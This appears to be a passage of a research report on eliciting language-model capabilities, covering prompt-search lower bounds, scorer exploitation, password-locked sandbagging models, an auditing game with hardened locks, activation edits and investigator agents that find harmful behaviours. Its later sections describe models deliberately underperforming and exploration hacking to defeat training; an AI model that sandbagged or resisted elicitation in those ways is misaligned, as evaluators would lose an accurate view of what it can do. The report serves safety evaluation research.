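If capability means the score under the best possible prompt, $S(p^{*})$, then $S(p) \le S(p^{*})$ for every prompt $p$, so every prompt's true score is a lower bound on capability. For example, GPT-4.1 mini scored 38% on HotpotQA with its starting prompt and 69% with GEPA's prompt, and both scores are lower bounds.

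The optimised score is not an upper bound on capability, because no search tries every prompt. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, point out that finding a better prompt shows only that the headroom was at least as large as the gain. They treat a strong starting score, or a handwritten prompt that brings no improvement, as a sign that little headroom is left, but not as proof.

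A failed search can be fair evidence that good prompts are rare in the source it sampled, such as the instructions that one language model tends to write. If 5% of the prompts from that source were good enough, 60 independent draws would miss them all less than 5% of the time. The failure doesn't rule out a good prompt of a kind that the source never produces.

### Is the score real?

The obvious objection to the first premise is that the winning prompt was lucky. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an evaluator tests each on its own sample of 100 items. The standard deviation of each measured accuracy is

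$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}.$$

The measured accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, and the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt will therefore appear to score about

$$70 + 1.87\times4.6 \approx 78.6\%,$$

although it is no better than the other 19. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The same calculation for other searches gives these average errors, in points:

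| Equally good prompts | 100 items each | 400 items each | 1,600 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.9 |

Most searches test all their prompts on the same items, so an easy sample raises every score together and doesn't change which prompt wins. If half the variance is shared this way, the error for 20 prompts and 100 items falls from 8.6 points to 6.1.

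Real prompts also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the genuine share as

$$\frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

If the true scores of the 20 prompts have a standard deviation of 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the highest-scoring prompt will appear about 12.7 points better than the average prompt. About 6.9 of those points are real and 5.8 are luck.

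*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) argues that choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data biases that score, whether or not anything was trained. Prompt search can therefore overfit even though it never changes the model's weights.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in GEPA, with Qwen3.5-4B as the target model. GEPA chose its final prompt using 16 validation items. Hu and Tang then scored the starting and final prompts on 600 items not used in the search. The tasks included TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 types, and Banking77, which involves sorting bank customers' queries into 77 types.

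| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two measures of gain differed by at most 3 points. These results concern GEPA's internal validation scores, not the gains reported in the GEPA paper, which come from separate test sets.

A small validation set did not always lead to a worse prompt. GEPA's gain on fresh items was about the same with 16 validation items as with 256, partly because the smaller set left more of the budget for trying new prompts. But for MIPROv2, the larger set raised this gain on TREC from 5.8 points to 11.4.

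Giummarra and colleagues compared validation gains with the gains that luck alone would produce. For each search, they took the score differences between the chosen prompt and the starting prompt on individual items and subtracted the average difference. They then flipped the signs at random to simulate as many prompts as the search had tried, and kept the best one. They repeated this 20,000 times. The target model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and one of the optimisers was SkillOpt, which edits a file of written advice that accompanies the prompt. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems. All figures are in points, and the scoring rules differ between rows.

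| Search | Validation gain | Typical gain from luck alone | Luck exceeds this 5% of the time | Gain on fresh items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Only one of the four searches had a validation gain larger than luck would usually produce, and it was also the only one whose gain clearly carried over to fresh items. SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6 points on validation, but SkillOpt compared 20 candidates on 50 items and GEPA only 3 on 100, so luck could more easily explain SkillOpt's gain. Four searches are too few to establish a rule, and Giummarra and colleagues offer the simulation as a diagnostic rather than a threshold.

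Fresh test items remove the bias. In the example with 20 equal prompts, the winner's luck on its first 100 items doesn't carry over to new ones, so its expected score there is 70%. The new score is still noisy, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points on 400 fresh items. An evaluator who measures 70% can state with 95% confidence that the true score is at least about 66%, which is the figure to use as the lower bound. The fresh set works only once, because the selection effect returns if the evaluator looks at the result, goes back to the search and tests another prompt on the same items.

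Even a small set of fresh items makes the reported gain more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions of their search loops on 64 unused items each, which took 128 rollouts. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points precisely would take several hundred items.

### Does the scorer measure the skill?

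If the scorer rewards something other than the skill being measured, the score can exceed what the model can do, which would make the bound false. Rejecting correct answers lowers the score, but the bound still holds because the model can do at least that well.

A preregistered study from October 2026 shows how easy it is to confuse a fault in the test conditions with damage to the model's abilities. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on three tasks, having fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main runs. The target model was Claude Haiku 4.5. On HotpotQA, the starting prompt stated four requirements besides answering correctly:

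- The reply must be a single object in JSON, a structured data format, and nothing else.
- The reply must cite paragraphs that appear in the supplied text.
- The answer must be at most 20 words long.
- If the text doesn't contain the answer, the reply must be "UNANSWERABLE".

The optimisers could rewrite the whole prompt and received only the accuracy score, which counts exact matches with the expected answer. They raised accuracy by 21 to 34 points, but the share of replies that broke the citation rule rose by 11 to 42 points, and violations of the length and "UNANSWERABLE" rules also increased. The optimisers appeared to have gained accuracy by giving up compliance with rules that the score did not measure.

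Han and Kim then noticed that violations of the different rules rose and fell together. The optimised prompts led the model to reason in plain text before writing the JSON object, so many replies reached the 200-token limit before any answer appeared. Under the study's rules, these replies counted as breaking every requirement that applied to them, and they made up 98% of the new citation violations. Han and Kim ran the same prompts again with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Figures are percentages, except changes in citation violations, which are in percentage points.

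| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3 | 53.6 | 40.6 | 51.7 |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3 | 62.2 | 63.9 | 54.9 |
| Replies without a readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7 | 27.5 | 47.0 | 13.9 |
| Replies without a readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in citation violations, 200 tokens | | +22.3 | +41.6 | +10.7 |
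| Change in citation violations, 1,024 tokens | | −3.6 | −3.3 | −2.2 |

The model's score of 40.6% with MIPROv2's prompt was a valid but weak lower bound on its ability to cite, which had not declined. A longer limit raised the score by 23 points and moved MIPROv2 from last place among the optimisers to first.

The optimised prompts changed how the model broke the instruction to output only JSON. With the starting prompt, about 90% of replies already broke it, mostly by putting formatting marks around the object, which a program can strip. With the optimised prompts and 1,024 tokens, between 26% and 62% of replies put reasoning before the object, compared with 3% for the starting prompt. The optimised prompts usually still contained the instruction. Whether this counts as failure depends on the skill in question, since a person can still get the answer from such a reply but a program that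 expects pure JSON can't use it.

Han and Kim also ran searches in which any reply that broke a requirement scored zero. With the longer limit, GEPA's prompts from these searches reached 54.9% accuracy instead of 62.2%, and TextGrad's reached 42.8% instead of 54.9%. Answering correctly in a fixed format is therefore a different task from answering correctly, and has a different lower bound. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can supply dangerous information should normally score only the information.

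Han and Kim analysed the token limit after seeing the results, without significance tests. They used one target model, and the damage was substantial only on HotpotQA. Each search made at most 500 calls to the target model and explored between one and ten prompts, so longer searches might find prompts that substantially reduce compliance with unscored requirements.

Overly generous scorers are the bigger danger, since a search will favour any prompt that exploits them. GEPA's prompt for gpt-6 partly reconstructed the scorer's rubric, and a badly designed reward can favour prompts that put every input in one class. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, show that when database code is moved between two systems, it may install without an error but still behave differently from the original. When they checked 216 migrated units against the real source database,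 only 108 were demonstrably correct.

Before optimising against a score, Grynets and colleagues run a "null agent" check, which tests whether an agent that does no useful work can still earn points. This catches crude faults, but a search may find subtler ones. Another safeguard is to grade the winning prompt's answers with a second scorer that the search never used, just as testing on fresh items guards against a lucky score. If the second scorer gives a much lower score, the search has probably exploited a flaw in the first.

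### Is the ability in the model or in the prompt?

Suppose a model correctly translates 5% of test sentences from a rare language when simply asked. Three prompts each raise its score to 60%. One contains a hint that the verb comes last, another has 20 sentences with their translations, and the third has the translations of all the test sentences.

A model that has the answers in its prompt has shown only that it can copy. Testing it on new sentences exposes this, because the old answers don't help with them.

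The 20 worked examples could have told the model which language it was dealing with and what kind of translation the evaluator wanted, in which case it already had the ability. Or they could have taught it the words. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain how a single example can show a model what is wanted. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One similar question with its answer shows which reply is wanted, without teaching the model any new arithmetic.

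The evaluator can tell the two explanations apart by looking at test sentences whose words appear in none of the examples. If the model translates them well, its ability came from training. If it succeeds only on words that the examples contain, it learned those words from the prompt.

The hint is the hardest case because a rule about verbs applies to new sentences as well as old ones, so fresh items can't show whether the model already knew the rule. Li and Liu (2026) offer a criterion in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They call the set of behaviours a model can practically produce within a limited budget its "accessible support", and they define elicitation as making these behaviours more likely and creation as adding to the set. They wrote about further training rather than prompts, but they say that new information can expand this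 set, and a prompt can supply it.

An evaluator can partly apply this criterion by sampling many answers without the hint. If the model translates a difficult sentence correctly once in 100 attempts, 300 attempts will produce at least one success 95% of the time. A success shows that the hint made the model more reliable at something it could already do. This works only for answers that are hard to guess, because a model with no skill at all will eventually get any yes-or-no question right. If all 300 attempts fail, the question stays open because, as Donoway and colleagues point out, a hidden ability and an absent one can produce the same behaviour before anyone intervenes.

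The length of a prompt also limits how much information it can give the model. A prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|V|$ carries at most $T\log_2|V|$ bits. The word "Absolutely", which raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on film reviews from 83% to 92%, carries at most 16 bits, far too little to describe the reviews, so nearly all of the ability must have come from the model. A 600-token page of instructions can carry up to about 9,400 bits, enough for a list of category names or a summary of a manual. A short prompt can still contain a decisive trick for one problem, but one that helps on hundreds of varied problems can't contain a separate trick for each.

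A more direct test changes only what the prompt supplies. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that process images as well as text, defines three success rates for a task that depends on earlier steps. "Natural capability" is the rate when the prompt supplies no results for those steps, "intrinsic capability" is the rate when it supplies correct results, and "resilience capability" is the rate when it supplies false ones.

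In the translation example, natural capability is 5% and intrinsic capability, given the word order, is 60%. If a false hint that the verb comes first also produced 60%, the content of the hint would not explain the gain, and perhaps any remark about grammar would have led to more careful translation. If the false hint lowered the score to 2%, the model would clearly be using the information in the hint.

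The 5% score is a valid lower bound on how well the model translates without being told the word order, and the 60% score is a valid lower bound on how well it translates when told. Whether the users the evaluator is concerned about could write the same hint matters more than whether the hint counts as elicitation. If the rule is in every textbook, they could, and the higher bound is the relevant one. If only an expert could supply the rule, the 60% score measures what the model and the expert can do together.

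Another objection concerns the meaning of "can". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as behaviour that stays well above a baseline on average over many prompts and persists despite small changes in wording. By that definition, a single successful prompt isn't enough to show a capability, especially if a slight rewording makes it fail.

This definition suits someone who wants to know what ordinary users will get. It suits a safety evaluator less well, because one person can find a fragile prompt that works and publish it for everyone to use. The lower bound holds for that exact prompt as long as its score holds on fresh items. Testing ten paraphrases still shows whether a user would need that exact wording or would probably succeed by asking in a similar way.

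### A bound under what conditions?

Li and Liu note that what a model can reach depends on the model, the way it generates text, the evaluation signal and the computing budget. A lower bound from prompt search depends on the same things. If a model scores 70% with a search tool, high reasoning effort and 16,000 tokens per answer, that score is little evidence of how the same model would perform with 200 tokens and no tools.

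The size of the search raises a subtler problem, because an optimised score can answer two different questions. One is how well this particular prompt works. The other is how well a search of a given size works on average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, write the second quantity as

$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{score on a fresh item under the prompt that a search with budget } B \text{ returns}\big],$$

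where the average also runs over the randomness of the search and the choice of development items.

An optimised score is a lower bound on capability as long as the prompt works on fresh items, even if nine out of ten searches would have missed that prompt. Comparing models is harder, because one search may fall further short of the best prompt than another. If model A has reached 70% and model B 60%, B may still be more capable, because its search may have missed a better prompt. Optimisation has changed the ranking of models in this way on chess puzzles. Giving each model its own search with the same budget, and repeating each search several times, makes the comparison fairer.

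Using one optimised prompt for every model doesn't solve the problem. Grynets and colleagues tested the same prompt rewrite on three deployments of a system that classifies what users want. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on one, fell by 3.4 on another and did not change on the third. They conclude that a prompt is optimised for a particular deployment, and that any record of the result should name that deployment. The same reasoning applies to tasks, so a low score with a prompt optimised elsewhere mostly shows that the prompt suits another model or task.

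### What to report with an elicited score

Published evaluations seldom give enough detail to reconstruct these conditions. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. They could read the full text of about a quarter of them. These are the shares of papers that reported each condition, counting only papers to which it applied:

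| Condition | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the abstract | 2.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, in the full text | 21.2% |
| Whether the model had tools, in the full text | 5.6% |
| Prompting strategy, in the full text | 71.9% |
| Date of the evaluation, in the full text | 18.4% |
| All applicable settings, in the full text | 1.18% |

The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of all abstracts still drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. A language model extracted the data, and the papers with available full texts are not a random sample. But both percentages are so low that moderate errors would hardly change the finding that full reporting is rare.

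Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. It covers the exact model version, the means of access, the date, reasoning mode and effort, tools, the software around the model, the prompting strategy, sampling settings and the number of runs per item. An optimised prompt requires a few more details, and a complete report of an elicited score might read like this:

> On 12 November 2026, version X of the model answered 70% of 400 fresh items correctly, and with 95% confidence its true accuracy is at least 66%. A second scorer, which the search did not use, marked 69% of the same answers correct. The model used high reasoning effort, no tools and at most 16,000 tokens per answer. Its prompt scored best on 300 other items among 40 candidates from a GEPA search of 5,000 rollouts. The prompt contains two worked examples and no facts about the subject. The starting prompt scored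 52% on the same fresh items.

The report should include the full prompt unless publishing it would be dangerous. Readers can then check what the prompt supplies, delete the parts that look like hints and measure the score again.

The same details matter even more when a search fails, because no search can show that a model fails the task under every possible prompt. An evaluator can report that "none of 40 prompts from a GEPA search of 5,000 rollouts exceeded 10%, at high reasoning effort and without tools", and another evaluator can test that claim by searching longer or adding the tools.

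## Finding abilities and behaviours that ordinary prompts miss

When a search finds no good prompt, either the model can't do the task or the search missed the prompt that would have shown it can. To learn how often searches miss, researchers need models whose abilities they already know, which they make by training an ordinary model to hide something it can do.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. They measured the hidden ability using the password, then tested how much of it they could bring out without the password.

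Password-locked models stand in for models that sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The substitute is imperfect because a locked model follows a fixed rule that its developers trained into it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might decide case by case, and might resist attempts to elicit the ability.

### What fine-tuning recovered in 2024

Greenblatt and colleagues say a model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A model can therefore have a capability that stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that elicits it.

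To lock a programming model, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B to give good solutions when the problem had the password at both ends, and to imitate the poor solutions of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, when the password was absent. They locked other models on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

Fine-tuning, which trains the model's weights further, recovered most of the hidden ability with very little data. On tasks with long answers, one correct demonstration was often enough. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked ability in others, even when their passwords were different.

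The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below their own performance with the password.

These experiments provide little evidence about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to stop clever prompts from unlocking their models, and they describe the models as poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods.

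*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared prompting with other methods. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), it found that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs, failed. Prompting may have succeeded partly because the locks were weak, since Le and colleagues also note that earlier locks offered only weak resistance to it.

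### An auditing game with harder locks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built locks that were meant to withstand prompting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams, with members from the institute and the research organisation FAR.AI. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team had to identify which models sandbagged without knowing how the red team had made them.

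Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar did this on almost everything unless three meaningless reserved tokens came before the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the input). Oak did this only on capture-the-flag problems, in which a model must use command-line tools to find a hidden piece of text, and it performed better if the list of available tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four.

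The table gives accuracy in per cent. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning problems. The tic-tac-toe opponent plays perfectly, so a draw counts as success.

| Model and task | Usual prompt | With password | Llama-3.3-70B before locking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 90 | 89 |
| Cedar, programming | 44 | 48 | 48 |
| Cedar, capture the flag | 31 | 58 | 56 |
| Cedar, graduate-level science | 37 | 45 | 49 |
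| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 |
| Oak, capture the flag | 28 | 41 | 56 |

Oak's password restored less than half of the performance lost to the lock. The red team's training may have damaged the underlying ability, or the password may unlock only part of it. So even when a model is locked on purpose, its performance with the password is only a lower bound on its ability.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It gave the models worked examples and tested 16 system prompts, including a psalm, a prayer for wisdom, a promise of points for right answers, instructions to act as the physicist Richard Feynman, and orders to do badly. The team reasoned that a psalm shouldn't help an honest model, so an improvement would be suspicious.

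But honest models improved too, and some gained more from prompting than Cedar did, including from prompts unrelated to the task. Of the five models, the blue team classified only Oak correctly, after a prompt raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by 8 points. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. A later analysis with the answers known found no significant difference between prompting gains on tasks where a model was sandbagging and on tasks where it wasn't.

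Cedar resisted prompting because the red team had trained it to. An earlier version had improved a lot when given worked examples, so the red team added worked examples and varied system prompts to the training data. The 16 prompts that failed against Cedar were therefore tested on a model hardened against such prompts. A model that had learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to unlock.

Neither Greenblatt and colleagues nor Taylor and colleagues tested an automatic prompt search. Sixteen fixed prompts are a small sample of one team's ideas, and they weren't adapted to the models' mistakes. We can't tell from these results how much a method such as GEPA would have recovered.

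Oak might be a reasonable target for such a search. It failed mainly by writing tool calls in the wrong format, using the label "function" where the software expected "name". GEPA's editing model could see this error in the transcript and add the correct format to the prompt. That might not be enough, because Oak also tended to repeat mistakes after seeing error messages, and the red team's own basic prompting did not restore its full performance. Cedar's errors were less informative. It would omit a word from a list it was sorting, as a weak model might, and the natural response is to add general advice to be careful.

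### One correct demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task it had time for, the team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, and kept the version that scored best. Cedar then exceeded its password-unlocked score on every task tested this way. The team ran out of time before training any model on capture-the-flag problems, the only ones Oak sandbagged on. In a later test, this kind of training raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

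That is far more than the 13 points that Oak's password unlocked, so the gain doesn't measure Oak's hidden ability. Choosing the best version by its evaluation score inflates such gains, and models can also learn new skills from a demonstration. In tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning moves.

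Honest models also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the blue team still suspected it of sandbagging. Even with training allowed, the team classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know why it did worse before.

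Demonstrations had to come from the right task. Training Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points because the same lock covered both tasks. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its capture-the-flag score.

### Editing activations

Le and colleagues brought out hidden abilities without changing any weights. They found the direction in which a locked model's activations differed between answering honestly and underperforming. Then, at a few selected layers, they set the activations' position along that direction to its honest value. On 11 locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in multiple-choice accuracy, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a third.

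The method can work with as few as two to five pairs of honest and underperforming runs, but in the main experiments the honest runs came from giving the model its password. An evaluator without the password must get honest runs some other way, such as by using a subject on which the model doesn't sandbag. That may work in some cases, because a direction found on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects. But the direction differed between models that had learned to sandbag in different ways.

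Methods that require access to a model's weights don't help someone who can only send it text. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that its edits have this requirement, and that people with the weights can already use fine-tuning.

### When search has nothing to climb

Suppose a model answers correctly only if the prompt contains one particular sequence of five tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible sequences, and every wrong one scores zero, even if four of its tokens are right, so the search can only guess. With 6.1 million rollouts, the most that any search described so far could use, its chance of success would be about 1 in 50 quadrillion.

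Now suppose that every token in its correct place makes the model a little more accurate. The search can try all 50,000 tokens in the first position, keep the best and move on to the second. It needs at most

$$5\times 50{,}000 = 250{,}000$$

trials, ignoring noise. The password is equally long in both cases. What makes the second search possible is partial credit.

All the search methods depend on some form of partial credit. If every prompt scores zero, CMA-ES has no ranking to use, GRPO makes no update and GEPA accepts no rewrite. GEPA's editing model can read the failed answers, but they contain no information about the password.

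Many real tasks offer partial credit. When the task is to sort bank customers' queries into 12 categories, each category name added to the prompt lets the model sort more of them correctly. Because the ability improves gradually as the prompt improves, a search can reach it in steps.

The same problem affects reinforcement learning on the model's weights. Greenblatt and colleagues had their locked models produce 640 answers per round, trained them on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. If one answer in 100 is right, each round contains about six good answers to learn from. If one in a million is right, the chance of getting even one in all 50 rounds is about 3%. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, where the imitated weak model sometimes succeeded. It did worse in mathematics, where the imitated model, Pythia-1B, was very bad, and it failed completely on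 a model locked to produce random tokens.

A model could in principle exploit this by underperforming so consistently that training never finds a good answer to reinforce, a strategy that Taylor and colleagues call exploration hacking. A correct demonstration avoids the problem because it shows the model a good answer, so the model doesn't have to produce one first. Worked examples in a prompt do something similar, which may be why they unlocked the early version of Cedar.

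How hard a password is to find also depends on the kind of text the search tends to generate. In a practice round of the auditing game, one model's password was the sentence "This query deserves special consideration, review it carefully!" at both ends of the system prompt. The sentence is about ten tokens long, so picking tokens at random would produce it once in about $10^{47}$ attempts. A language model that gave each of its tokens a 10% chance would produce it once in 10 billion attempts. That is still too rare to find in practice, but a search that generates ordinary sentences could find a natural trigger long before it found Cedar's reserved tokens. The red team also trained this model with more than 40 false passwords so that similar sentences would not work.

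Most prompt optimisers rewrite the instructions but not the list of tools, so they may be unable to reach Oak's trigger, two-space indentation. A search that did vary the formatting might try two spaces within a few attempts. But by the formula for comparing two prompts, it would need about 200 independent rollouts per prompt to tell Oak's 41% from its 28%.

A finer score helps only if it changes before the ability appears. In one locked model, Le and colleagues gradually moved the activations from the locked position to the honest one. Accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply around 60% of the way, and then levelled off. Before the rise, a search that measured only accuracy would have shown no progress, even though it was getting closer to the honest position.

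### Searching for behaviours

A search can also look for behaviours, such as stating a common misconception as fact, rather than abilities. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an "investigator" model to write prompts that elicit chosen behaviours. The investigator receives either a description of a behaviour or the exact text that the target model should produce, and writes a prompt to elicit it. Because it has learned from many examples, it can handle a new behaviour without a new search.

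Write $y$ for the wanted reply, $p$ for the prompt and $\pi$ for the investigator. Training raises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log M(y\mid p)\big] + \beta_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(p\mid y)\big] + \beta_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log M(p)\big],$$

where $M(y\mid p)$ is the probability that the target model replies with $y$, $M(p)$ is the probability that it would itself write the text $p$, and the averages run over wanted replies and the investigator's prompts for them. The first term rewards prompts that work, the second rewards variety and the third rewards natural wording.

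If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1, the best investigator draws each prompt in proportion to $M(p)\,M(y\mid p)$. Suppose only two prompts can produce a sentence. One tells the model to repeat the sentence and works 90% of the time. The other is the start of a story that leads up to the sentence. It works 30% of the time, but its $M(p)$ is ten times as high. The prompts' relative weights are $1\times0.9$ and $10\times0.3$, so the investigator should choose the story opening 77% of the time.

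Training has three stages:

1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target model's replies, then train the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. This is cheap because the target model produces the replies.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for a wanted reply, and train it to prefer those that make the reply more likely.
3. Repeat the second stage, but penalise prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

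The third stage exists because the second tends to find a single trick. When the targets were sentences, many prompts told the model to repeat the sentence. When Li and colleagues penalised that, later versions found other tricks, such as opening with a topic heading or a table of facts that led naturally to the target. The combined investigator produced more varied prompts, and the best of its attempts worked better than the best from the second stage alone.

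A described behaviour has no single correct reply, so the search first finds a reply that would show the behaviour and then looks for a prompt that produces it. Searching for the prompt directly worked much worse. For hallucinations, Li and colleagues used 3,600 false answers to common questions as targets. For odd behaviours, they used 3,804 descriptions from a psychiatric manual, such as having intrusive thoughts and suppressing them with repeated actions. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The table shows how often at least one of 25 prompts worked:

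| Training of the investigator | Hallucinations | Odd behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| First two stages | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All three stages | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Most of the success comes from the first stage, with 25 attempts per target. Pooling 75 prompts from three versions of the investigator raised the success rate for hallucinations to 93%.

These percentages don't measure how often the model behaves this way in ordinary use. The grader was also lenient in at least one published example, where the goal was to elicit the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The successful prompt was a first-person story by someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued it, which looks more like fiction than a mistaken belief. The same Llama model was both target and grader, so a second grader would have been a useful check.

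### Behaviours too rare to sample

Li and colleagues' method works partly because the reward is a probability rather than a success or failure. A one-in-a-million reply would almost never appear in a sample, but the target model's token probabilities still show whether a new prompt makes it more likely.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab whose researchers worked on the investigators, has extended this to rare behaviours. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, explains that the reward for rare behaviours is too sparse to learn from. Transluce therefore samples replies from a separate "proposal" model and uses them to compute the "propensity bound", a lower limit on how strongly the target model tends towards the behaviour.

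The standard way to build such a bound is as follows. Let $r(y)$, between 0 and 1, measure how fully a reply shows the behaviour, and let $q$ be the proposal model. Then

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim M(\cdot\mid p)}\big[r(y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log r(y) + \log M(y\mid p) - \log q(y)\big].$$

In the simplest case, the proposal model always writes the same reply, and that reply fully shows the behaviour. The first and last terms are then zero, and the bound is the log-probability of that reply under the target model. If the reply has a probability of one in a billion under prompt A and one in a million under prompt B, the bound is −20.7 for A and −13.8 for B. A thousand sampled replies would almost certainly not include that reply under either prompt, but the bound still shows that B is closer to producing it.

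Transluce trained agents in this way to write realistic prompts for open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, according to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. The bound needs the target model's token probabilities, so it can't be computed for a closed model that returns only text. It also wouldn't help a search for a password if no partial password changes the probability of a right answer, because the smoother score would then be as flat as the original one.

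By July 2026, the lab had a public catalogue, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), of more than 1,300 patterns of surprising and sometimes harmful behaviour elicited by automated methods. *WeirdChat* notes that such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved, and often come to light only after widespread use.

### Why the prompts have to look natural

If a model shows a dangerous skill in response to a strange prompt, that is good evidence that it has the skill. With an unwanted behaviour, however, the concern is usually what will happen to ordinary users. If a model gives bad advice only after a string of gibberish, hardly anyone will receive that advice.

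The naturalness term in the investigators' training only partly solves this, since a fluent prompt can still be one that nobody would send. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches over categories of questions instead of individual prompts, looking for categories general enough to occur in real use but specific enough to trigger the behaviour reliably. A category is also more useful to the developer than one prompt, because it describes a set of situations.

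Even with realistic prompts, a search aimed at failures is a poor way to estimate how common they are. Anthropic gives this warning about its own frequency estimates, because its researchers deliberately looked for interesting failures and often adapted the scenarios to the models they were working with. If another model fails less often in the same scenario, it may be better behaved, or nobody may have found the version of the scenario that triggers its failures. Comparing two models with a prompt optimised for one of them has the same problem.

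*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) separates measuring a behaviour from searching for one. A researcher names a behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios and measures how often and how severely the behaviour appears in them. The published results cover four behaviours on 16 models. The measured rates depend on how closely the generated scenarios resemble real use.

### How evaluators combine the methods

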